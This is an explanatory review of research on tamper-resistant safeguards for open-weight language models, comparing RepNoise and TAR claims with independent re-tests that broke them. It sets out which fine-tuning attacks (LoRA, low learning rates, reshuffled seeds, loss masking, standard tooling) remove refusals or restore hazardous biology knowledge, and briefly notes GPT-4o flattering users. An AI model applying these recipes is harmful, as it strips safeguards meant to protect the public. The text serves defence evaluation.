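# How claims of tamper resistance in open-weight language models hold up under independent attack

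## Open weights, fine-tuning and what a durability claim promises

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what text the model produces. Before release, developers usually add safeguards by training the model further to refuse harmful requests or to lack hazardous knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can try to undo these safeguards with more training. In this research, tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations, and a safeguard is durable if tampering cannot easily remove it. Several groups have published training methods meant to make safeguards durable, but when other researchers attacked the resulting models, the safeguards often held up much less well than the original papers suggested.

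### What a user can do with the weights

A company that serves a model over the internet runs it on its own computers, where it can filter requests and answers, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. A person who downloads the weights runs the model on a different machine and can leave out any filter the developer supplied, because the filter is a separate program. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can monitor such use centrally or recall the copies. They compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

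The only safeguards left are those stored in the weights, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and users are free to edit the weights. They can delete some of them (pruning) or alter the model's internal activations while it runs, but the usual method is fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them more burdensome. If they are right, the useful thing to measure is how much work the attacker has to do.

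### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, usually far smaller than the original training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Fine-tuning raises that probability for the responses in the examples. The loss measures how far there is to go. In Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, it takes the standard form

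loss = −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, uᵢ for the user's request in example i, sᵢ for the standing instructions that precede it, and aᵢ for the response the trainer wants. A response with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss; one with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. A model that reliably refuses gives harmful answers very low probabilities, so an attacker who trains on harmful answers starts with a high loss and a strong push away from refusal.

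The gradient supplies the direction of that push. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight went up slightly, and moving every weight the opposite way lowers the loss. One such update is a step:

θ (new) = θ (old) − η × g

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Most of the attacks discussed below use the AdamW optimiser, which also rescales the update for each weight separately, but the learning rate still sets the overall size. A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model in the steps available, while one that is too high makes the updates overshoot and can wreck the model's general abilities along with its safeguard.

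Each training step uses a gradient computed from a batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, so the amount of data processed depends on the batch size as well as the number of steps. With a batch size of 64, 1,000 steps process 64,000 examples (with repeats if the dataset is smaller), compared with 32,000 for a batch size of 32. One pass through the dataset is called an epoch.

A schedule changes the learning rate over the run. Many schedules start with a warm-up, in which the rate rises gradually from near zero. This keeps the first few updates small, which helps when the earliest gradients are very large. With a linear warm-up of 100 steps towards a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the tenth step uses a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. After the peak, the rate often follows a cosine decay, which brings it smoothly back towards zero.

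Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) explains that where a layer of the model turns an input x into Wx, LoRA makes it Wx + BAx and trains only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An attacker can therefore fine-tune a large model with much less memory and share the result as a small file that others can add to their own copies.

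### Refusing and not knowing

Most released chat models have a safeguard of the first kind, refusal training. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, although it may well be able to answer them. Researchers test this safeguard by giving the model harmful requests and rating its replies, usually with another language model as judge. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 and reported the share that scored 5 as the harmfulness rate.

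Later work often uses the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. The rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) has the judge decide whether the model refused, then rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the reply was, giving the higher mark in cases of doubt. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets it out, is

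score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where refusal is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A compliant reply with ratings of 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A reply that complies but consists of gibberish, with the lowest mark on both, scores 0, just as a refusal does. A low score can therefore mean a working safeguard or a broken model.

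The other kind of safeguard targets what the model knows. Unlearning methods train a model to lose the contents of a forget set, such as papers on dangerous areas of virology, and use a retain set of other text to preserve its other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a clever prompt may get past a refusal but cannot draw out knowledge the model does not have. They were thinking mainly of models that a provider runs on its own computers. The same protection is much harder to achieve in an open-weight model, because its users can retrain it at will.

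Li and colleagues also built the usual test for this kind of safeguard. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and a successful defence should keep the score close to that. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the hazardous material, because publishing the hazardous material itself would help people who want to misuse it. The test is therefore a proxy. Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

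### How little it took in 2023

Three papers from October 2023 show why researchers sought more durable safeguards. Qi and colleagues took Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model with extensive refusal training, and fine-tuned all its weights on 10 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack took five training steps, with a batch size of 10 and five epochs. The harmfulness rate on 330 separate test requests rose from 0.3% to 50%. With 50 or 100 examples, it reached about 80%.

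In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar attack on eight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, they report 25 epochs and a batch size larger than the dataset, which implies roughly 25 training steps. They tested the models on 200 questions from categories absent from the training examples. The Llama 2 model violated its safety rules on none of these questions before the attack and on 98.5% afterwards; the other seven models ended between 98% and 99.5%. Llama 2's average score on six tests of general ability barely changed, from 47.2 to 47.3.

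Larger models were vulnerable too. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on the 70-billion-parameter version, with one GPU and a budget under $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5, again with general test scores intact. The results of the three papers are not directly comparable, because Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, whereas the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues counted only replies with the worst possible rating. But all three found that fine-tuning weakened the models' safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) still found an attack that pushed each of 21 open-weight models above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale.

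Someone who only wants a better assistant can also weaken the safeguard without noticing, by fine-tuning on harmless data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that could provably remove unsafe capabilities without ruining the model. They suggested a more modest goal, a guarantee that a model resists LoRA fine-tuning up to a certain rank. Later defences included RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024. Their developers claimed that both resisted far longer attacks than the ones described above.

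### The parts of a durability claim

Qi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on durability, call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it or if removing it that way is "significantly harder". "Harder" needs a measure before anyone can test it. Written out in full, a durability claim has this form:

for every attack in class A that costs no more than budget B, the attacked model's safety score stays at or above s, and the defended model's usefulness stays at or above u.

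The attack class specifies which fine-tuning methods, data, learning rates and schedules the attacker may use. The budget may be measured in steps, examples, computing time or money. "Safety score" means any measure on which higher is safer, so StrongREJECT scores and WMDP-Bio accuracy, on which higher is less safe, have to be inverted first.

The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, claims that it scores below 30% on WMDP-Bio after any full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers, at learning rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and for at most 1,000 steps of 64 examples. The developer also claims that the defence lowers Heron's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than two points. A tester uses LoRA instead, and Heron reaches 58% on WMDP-Bio after 400 steps. This is bad news for anyone relying on Heron, but it does not refute the developer's claim, which covers only full-parameter fine-tuning.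 The same result would have refuted the claim if the developer had written only that Heron withstands 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

If the claim includes the class of attack but not the budget, so that Heron simply "resists full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers", a run of 6,000 steps that reaches 60% refutes this version but not the original. Without the usefulness condition, a model that picks answers at random before and after any attack would meet the rest of the claim, because it scores about 25% on WMDP-Bio, but nobody would want to use it.

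An attack that gets past a model's refusals but leaves it incoherent has also not produced a dangerous tool. Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that lower the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its starting value. They treat this as a practical rule for their benchmark, not a general requirement. This limit on damage from the attack is easy to confuse with the separate condition on how much the defence itself harms the model's usefulness.

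### Average case and worst case

The words "every attack" matter most in the claim. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of thinking about failure. Safety work deals largely with accidents, so engineers estimate how often each kind of failure occurs and try to reduce the expected harm. In security work, an adversary chooses the failure. An attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million uses. The average loss is therefore a poor guide, and the defender has to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause.

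Suppose Heron's developer tests 20 attacks within the stated class. Eighteen leave WMDP-Bio accuracy at 26% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 29.4%, below the promised limit of 30%, but the claim is false because two attacks push accuracy above that limit. An attacker who learns which two work will use one of them.

Average-case results are still useful for well-meaning developers who fine-tune on datasets such as Alpaca. A defence that makes accidental damage rarer is worth having even if a determined attacker can break it, but it should not be called protection against misuse. Qi and colleagues say that most stakeholders in open-weight models want both kinds of protection but care more about the worst case, since one successful adversary may be enough to cause the harm.

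They compare defences to household safes and do not conclude that a defence must stop every attack. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The tools correspond to the class of attacks, and the minutes to the attack budget. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) further limits the TL-15 test to attacks on the door and front face. The rating doesn't cover attacks on the back of the safe or attacks that last longer than 15 minutes, and buyers can plan around those limits.

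The comparison makes open-weight models look more secure than they are in one respect, because a downloaded model has no alarm. Fifteen minutes of resistance can be enough if an alarm brings the police in ten. But an attacker can work on a downloaded model in private for as long as the money lasts, start again from a fresh copy after each failure, and share the altered weights after a success. A budget of 1,000 steps should therefore be judged against what an attacker can afford, and the class of attacks against what an attacker would try. No developer can run every attack in a reasonably broad class, so surviving a list of them supports the claim but doesn't prove it, while a single success within the class and budget refutes it. For this reason, Qi and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which testers design against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

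## What the authors of RepNoise and TAR claimed

RepNoise and TAR both take an existing chat model and train it further before release. RepNoise aims to make refusal durable. TAR has one version for refusal and others that remove knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and its developers focused their testing on the knowledge versions. Qi and colleagues later chose these two defences for their durability study because both teams had specified what kind of attacker they were defending against and what would count as failure.

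### How RepNoise works

As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the layer's internal representation of the text. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful text largely intact and only routes the output around them. Fine-tuning can then restore the harmful answers quickly. RepNoise tries to wreck the representations themselves, by minimising

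loss = ℓ(stability) + α × ℓ(noise) − β × ℓ(ascent)

The stability term is the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text, and it keeps the model useful. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise at each layer. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, and it carries a minus sign, so training raises that loss and makes the answers less likely. The constants α and β weight the noise and ascent terms.

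Rosati and colleagues define resistance by the worst case, as the smallest number of training steps any attack needs to succeed. The defender tries to make that number as large as possible. They also ask that a defended model keep its abilities, remain trainable on harmless tasks, and withstand harmful examples that the defender never saw.

### What RepNoise withstood

The main test used Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model that Qi and colleagues had broken with 10 examples in 2023. The attack data came from BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. Rosati and colleagues ran six attacks, fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 examples at each of three learning rates (3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵). A classifier rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's mean score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. The RepNoise model, which also started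 at 0.05, ended between 0.08 and 0.13.

The defence depended heavily on the noise term. A model trained with only the stability and ascent terms partly resisted the weakest attack, with a score of 0.26, but reached 0.77 at the highest learning rate, no better than an undefended model. The defence also depended on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first ten layers during defence training, attacks raised the score above 0.7. Freezing the top layers made almost no difference.

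Qi and colleagues summarise the claim as consistent refusal of over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. This slightly overstates the original results, which are mean classifier scores, not counts of refusals. Even if the scores are read as rates of harmful answers, four of the six would imply refusal rates just under 90%.

RepNoise lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 0.46 to 0.45, and the largest drop on any of seven benchmarks was 0.02. The defended model also learned five harmless text-generation tasks about as well as the original. If both findings hold up, RepNoise easily meets the usefulness condition of a durability claim.

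The main weakness of RepNoise is the narrow range of attacks it resists. Rosati and colleagues did test it on kinds of harm it had not been trained on, by leaving out categories such as crime or privacy and then attacking with 1,000 examples from them. The scores stayed at or below 0.14. But the omitted categories still came from BeaverTails, so the attack data resembled the defence data in style and source. Rosati and colleagues report that switching to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues (2023), can break the defence. Defending a model on harmful questions also did not protect it against training to produce toxic text.

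The RepNoise paper lists other limits. Higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, and its success depends on choosing its own training settings carefully. Harmless fine-tuning may also weaken it. After training on one of the five harmless tasks, the weakest of the six attacks brought the harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training. The paper warns in a footnote that an attacker who searches thoroughly over settings can still succeed, so RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". The paper's earlier title, which the TAR paper cites, made the stronger claim that RepNoise "effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs".

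### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It begins with an ordinary unlearning step, in which the model, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learns to map each token of hazardous text to a fixed random vector. This step alone is fragile, since fine-tuning attacks raise WMDP-Bio accuracy from 27.3% to an average of 59.4%.

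The second stage looks for weights θ that minimise

λ(TR) × E[ L(TR)( attack(θ); D(TR) ) ] + λ(retain) × L(retain)( θ; D(retain) )

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. L(TR), the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attack has worked. The defender measures it on D(TR), hazardous text held back from the simulated attacker. L(retain) penalises the loss of general ability. It combines the language-modelling loss on harmless text, D(retain), with the squared distance between the model's internal activations on that text and its activations before this stage began. The two λs set how much each loss counts, and are 4 and 1 for biology.

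Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy for L(TR) after trying to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. In that earlier version, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over every possible next token. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so an even spread gives a loss of about 11.8. TAR rewards a model for staying close to this even spread on hazardous text throughout the attack.

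In each round of training, TAR fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and computes the tamper-resistance loss at intervals. It then restores the weights from before the attack and updates them. Computing the exact gradient for those weights would require tracing back through every simulated step, so TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The biology model went through 750 such rounds.

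Training simulated attacks of only 64 steps, in the hope that resistance would carry over to longer ones. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, a level at which the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.1%. On a model defended with LLMU, an older unlearning method, the same attack took under 20 steps to bring the loss down to the range where knowledge often returns. Simulating longer attacks during training generally made the resistance last longer.

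The simulated attacks were less varied than this result might suggest. The six biology attacks combined three arrangements of data with two learning rates (2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵). All six updated every weight, used the AdamW optimiser with a batch size of 64, and had no warm-up.

### What TAR's authors reported

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published a revised *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. For biology, the paper mainly compares TAR with older unlearning methods, including RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP test. The post-attack figures are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks.

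| Model | General knowledge, before attack | WMDP-Bio, before attack | WMDP-Bio, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |

All three defences lowered the model's score to near the 25% expected from guessing. After the attacks, the RMU model regained most of its lost score, while the TAR average was only about 10 points above guessing. For chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR averaged 27.1% and 28.6% after attack, but the undefended model scored only 47.8% and 46.4% on those tests, so an attacker had less to recover.

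TAR lowers accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology (first column) by 12.6 points, while RMU lowers it by 1.5. Guessing would score 25%, so TAR's drop from 67.3% to 54.7% removes about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. A developer can reduce this loss by choosing a gentler setting. In the 2024 version, lowering λ(TR) from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge accuracy from 54.9% to 62.5%, but it also raised WMDP-Bio accuracy after attack from 31.3% to 40.8%.

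TAR did much less for refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks, each with ten passes over 541 harmful conversations (about 170 steps at a batch size of 32), and then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a refusal) succeeded. In the results table, the average success rate was 63.9% for TAR (61.7% in the running text) and 72.5% for the same Llama 3 model with ordinary refusal training. Before any tampering, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary one, and the TAR model's rating on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Qi and colleagues called the claimed benefit for refusal marginal and left this version out of their re-test.

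The same table contains an early outside test of RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues ran their five attacks on the model Rosati and colleagues had released, and the jailbreak success rate rose from 18.8% to 74.5%. The learning rates were at most 4 × 10⁻⁵, well inside the range RepNoise was supposed to withstand, but the harmful conversations came from a different dataset. The result fits the limit Rosati and colleagues had stated.

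### From thousands of steps to hundreds

According to the abstract of the 2024 version of the TAR paper, adversaries cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the introduction specifies 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps. The abstract of the 2025 version has "hundreds" instead of "thousands".

| Biology version of TAR | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
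| Number of test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Steps per attack | 1,000, and 5,000 in two cases | 500 by default |
| WMDP-Bio before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| WMDP-Bio after attack, average | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The figure of 5,000 steps was based on two of the 28 attacks, both using biology texts that were not used in TAR's training. At a batch size of 64, the attack budget in the headline claim shrank from 320,000 examples (5,000 steps) to 32,000 (500 steps).

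The tests must have changed in other ways too. One of the simpler unlearning methods in the comparison averaged 57.2% after attack in the 2024 version and 66.0% in the 2025 version, although the later attacks were at most half as long. One visible difference is that the later version averages each figure over three runs with different random seeds. The acknowledgements also thank Qi and four co-authors of the durability study for useful discussions. That study came out in December 2024, between the two versions, and tested the original claim of 5,000 steps and 28 attacks. It mostly used a second copy of the biology model that TAR's developers had released in the meantime.

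Anyone who cites TAR should therefore specify the version. A regulator who read only the 2024 abstract would believe that the defence withstands an attack budget its developers no longer claim.

### What the averages hide

Tamirisa and colleagues summarise each defence by its average over all attacks, so the result depends on which attacks they included. Of the 28 biology attacks in 2024, 20 used the same biology-related slice of the Pile, a public text collection. TAR's simulated attacks had also used this dataset. Most of the 20 varied the optimiser, the schedule or the batch size. Only two of the 28 used LoRA. Both succeeded, and Tamirisa and colleagues write that TAR is "currently not robust" to such attacks.

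Suppose that 26 attacks leave WMDP-Bio accuracy at 28% and the two LoRA attacks raise it to 65%. The average is

(26 × 28 + 2 × 65) / 28 = 30.6%

This average looks like the score of a model that has stayed close to guessing, and it is close to the 31.3% reported in 2024. If the testers had run 14 attacks of each kind, with the same outcomes, the average would have been 46.5%. The defence would be equally strong in both cases, because an attacker would use LoRA and get 65%.

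The 2025 version makes it possible to check this on real numbers, because Tamirisa and colleagues print the result of every attack. Eighteen of the 26 biology attacks left TAR between 24% and 30%, which is an excellent result. The other eight were as follows:

| Attack on TAR (two runs of each kind) | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|
| Adadelta, a different optimiser | 43% and 44% |
| A schedule that repeatedly lowers the learning rate and restarts it | 53% and 52% |
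| A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, without and with warm-up | 60% and 61% |
| LoRA | 68% and 62% |

The undefended model scores 70.5%, so the best attack recovered nearly all of its performance. On average, TAR beats RMU by about 30 points. Under the most damaging attack for each, TAR reaches 68% and RMU 71%, which narrows the gap to about 3 points. Both figures are averages of three runs, so the true worst cases may be higher.

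The 2025 paper says accuracy after attack is near random chance "for nearly all attacks", which overstates a result of 18 out of 26. Its abstract also says without qualification that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards after hundreds of steps. By the standard set out earlier, the paper's own LoRA results refute that sentence. One could still claim that TAR holds WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 30% against 500 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW, at learning rates of 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁵, with a constant rate or a short warm-up, on the kinds of data tested.

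RepNoise's authors worried about learning rates that were too high. TAR, however, failed at a rate ten times lower than the lowest in its simulated biology attacks, even though smaller updates would normally do less damage in the same number of steps. Its authors' explanation is that TAR is sensitive to the range of attacks it trains against, which included neither the low rate nor LoRA.

The TAR paper predicted that further training could easily close such gaps, and gave some evidence. Early versions of TAR failed against an attack that combined hazardous and harmless text, which raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 63.9%. Adding a similar 64-step attack to those simulated in training cut accuracy under the full 1,000-step attack to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. A developer can therefore patch a known weakness, but the protection depended heavily on including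 one particular kind of attack, and an attacker can look for one that the developer left out.

Both versions of the TAR paper claim resistance only to supervised fine-tuning, not to other ways of editing the weights. The 2025 version adds that TAR doesn't specifically defend against jailbreak prompts. In the 2024 version, Tamirisa and colleagues concede that tamper resistance means an adversary needs more resources at first but "can eventually be circumvented".

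## Repeating the authors' attacks with new random seeds and standard software

The simplest independent test of a defence is to rerun its developers' own attack on the model they released. If the safeguard fails, nobody can object that the attack lay outside the claim. The durability study by Qi and colleagues, presented at ICLR in 2025, begins this way. Its ten authors worked at Princeton and Google. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had already broken several published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model).

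### Keeping to the developers' terms

Qi and colleagues downloaded the RepNoise and TAR models that the two teams had released. Training their own versions would have left room for the complaint that they had built the defences badly. For TAR, they say they used the second copy of the biology model by default because TAR's developers asked them to.

The study also tests only the kind of attacker each team described. Both teams considered only fine-tuning, so the study leaves out pruning and other ways of editing weights. For RepNoise, it uses the same three learning rates as the original paper.

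Qi and colleagues checked with both teams that they had reimplemented the methods correctly, and they thank Rosati, Tamirisa and two other TAR authors for comments on the manuscript. This makes it less likely that Qi and colleagues simply misunderstood either method, though it doesn't mean that the developers endorsed the conclusions.

### The same attack in a different order

Fine-tuning normally involves some chance. The training software shuffles the examples in an order determined by a number called the random seed, so a new seed groups different examples into each batch. Because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different weights.

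The RepNoise attack code had no such randomness. It did not shuffle the examples, and the attacked model always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding) when answering the test questions. Repeating the attack would therefore have given the same score every time. The published result for each setting comes from a single order of the examples, which was the same for all three learning rates.

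Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and kept everything else the same, including the model, the code, the data and the classifier that scored the answers. They ran each of the six attacks five times. Each attack made one pass through 1,000 or 10,000 examples in batches of four, so it took 250 or 2,500 steps.

The published scores lay within the range of the new ones, and the original code reproduced the published scores when shuffling was turned off again. Rosati and colleagues had reported their results accurately. But at two of the three learning rates, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended Llama model under the same attack. Qi and colleagues report no such match at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Rosati and colleagues had defined resistance by the best attack available to an adversary, so by their own definition it should be judged by the most harmful run.

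TAR's code enabled shuffling, but a later command could replace the random order with the order in the file, or override the user's seed with a default one. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the dataset before the program loaded it.

They then repeated three of the 28 attacks from the 2024 TAR paper five times each. Each attack updated every weight for 1,000 steps on text from TAR's forget set, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

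| Attack on TAR | Published WMDP-Bio accuracy after attack | Best of five new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 32, no warm-up | No recovery | Over 60% |
| Batch size 64, no warm-up | About 45% | Over 60% |
| Batch size 64, warm-up of 30 steps | No recovery | Over 60% |

The undefended Llama model scores about 71%. The published figures again fell within the range of the five runs. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 2024 figures appear to describe the first copy of the model, judging by the accuracies before attack, whereas the new runs used the second. This does not affect the main finding that the developers' own attacks could recover most of the lost accuracy on the model they had asked Qi and colleagues to test.

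Lucky guessing cannot explain a score of 60%. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points. The best of five such models would typically score between 26% and 27%.

The 2025 version of the TAR paper seems to contradict this. It averages each attack over three seeds and reports averages between 24% and 30% for full-parameter attacks of this general kind. If one run had reached 60%, the other two would have had to average 15%, far below random guessing, to bring the mean down to 30%. So probably none of those runs succeeded. One likely reason is that they were half as long, at 500 steps. Another possible reason is that the code still had the shuffling fault, in which case changing the seed would have had little effect.

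### What repetition is worth to an attacker

Suppose that one run of an attack succeeds with probability p, where success means, say, pushing WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60%. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.4 on each run, a single run will probably fail, but five independent runs have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92).

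| Chance that one run succeeds | At least one success in 5 runs | At least one success in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

These values of p are illustrative. Qi and colleagues chart the spread of their results but do not estimate a success rate. They do describe the TAR attack with a 30-step warm-up as highly variable and prone to occasional failure.

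The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p stays the same. Both assumptions are reasonable when an attacker starts each run from a fresh copy of the model and changes only the seed, since p is then the share of possible orders that lead to success. If the seed has no effect, the runs are not independent. Because of the fault in TAR's code, five runs could have been identical, and the chance of success would have stayed at p.

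The attacker must also recognise when a run has succeeded. This is easy when the goal is to remove refusals, because the attacker can see whether the model complies. It is harder when the goal is to recover knowledge, since an attacker who lacks that knowledge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. But WMDP-Bio is public, so the attacker can score every run on it and keep the best one.

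If each run succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once. At p = 40%, that is 2.5 runs, or 2,500 steps if each run takes 1,000. A defence that works only by making attacks unreliable therefore multiplies the expected number of steps by 1/p, and it would have to hold p to 1% to multiply them by 100. That would be a useful defence, but five test runs could not show that p is so low. If p were 20%, all five would still fail about a third of the time. With 95% confidence, five failures in a row rule out only values of p above about 45%, and twenty in a row rule out values above about 14%.

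Developers also leave unclear how an attack budget applies to repeated runs. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power and unrestricted access to the weights, and give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit, but they do not limit the number of attempts. Developers should state whether the budget covers one run or all runs together. The distinction does not affect the 2024 claim about TAR, because five runs of 1,000 steps total 5,000 steps, the length of the longest attack that claim covered.

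Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because the defender can't control which seed an attacker uses. A mean over seeds can mislead in the same way as TAR's mean over different attacks. If five runs end at 25%, 26%, 27%, 61% and 63%, the mean is about 40%, but an attacker keeps the model that scores 63%.

Unlike an attacker, a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service usually has no reason to repeat the run until the safeguard breaks, so any damage is accidental and the result is close to a random draw. The mean describes the expected damage across many such companies, though in this example the share of runs that broke the safeguard (two in five) would be more informative. A tester who reports the maximum should also give the number of runs, because adding runs can only raise the maximum. The tester should also attack the undefended model the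 same number of times.

### Replacing the custom training software

Both teams had written their own training programs for the attacks. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues replaced these with standard tools from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and maintains widely used free software for training them. An attacker would probably start with such tools because they are easy to get and many people have already found and fixed their bugs.

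The evaluators repeated the six attacks on RepNoise with standard software, keeping the settings and data and again using five seeds. The attacks became stronger and more consistent, and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker no longer needed some luck with the seed, as they had with the original program.

The main text of the study says that the two experiments differ only in the training program, but the appendix describes two further differences. One is an error in how the original code computed the loss. Examples in a batch have to be the same length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The original attack trained the model to predict every token, including the question and the padding. Suppose that a question of 20 tokens and a harmful answer of 60 share a batch with an example of 200 tokens. The program adds 120 padding tokens, and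 the harmful answer makes up only 30% of the tokens the model is trained to predict in that example. Qi and colleagues computed the loss on the answer alone (loss masking), so the whole update trained the model to give harmful answers.

This error probably weakened the original attack, but it can't fully explain why RepNoise seemed to work. The undefended model lost its safeguard under the same faulty code, and so did the RepNoise model with an unlucky seed.

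The two experiments also differed in how the attacked models generated their answers. The first used greedy decoding, while the second drew each token at random from the most probable candidates, which together held 60% of the probability. A model can give a harmful answer under one method and a harmless one under the other, so some of the change in scores may come from the decoding method rather than the training. Qi and colleagues do not separate these effects. Their result shows that a competent attack with common tools defeats RepNoise, but not how much the trainer itself contributed.

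Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. They left this overlap in place for these comparisons, but it could have made either the defence or the attack look more effective than it was. They therefore built new sets from BeaverTails with no overlap, with 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. RepNoise again did no better than the undefended model. The new attack data may have been somewhat more potent than the old, because where a question had several harmful answers, they chose the one that the classifier rated worst. But both models were attacked with the same data.

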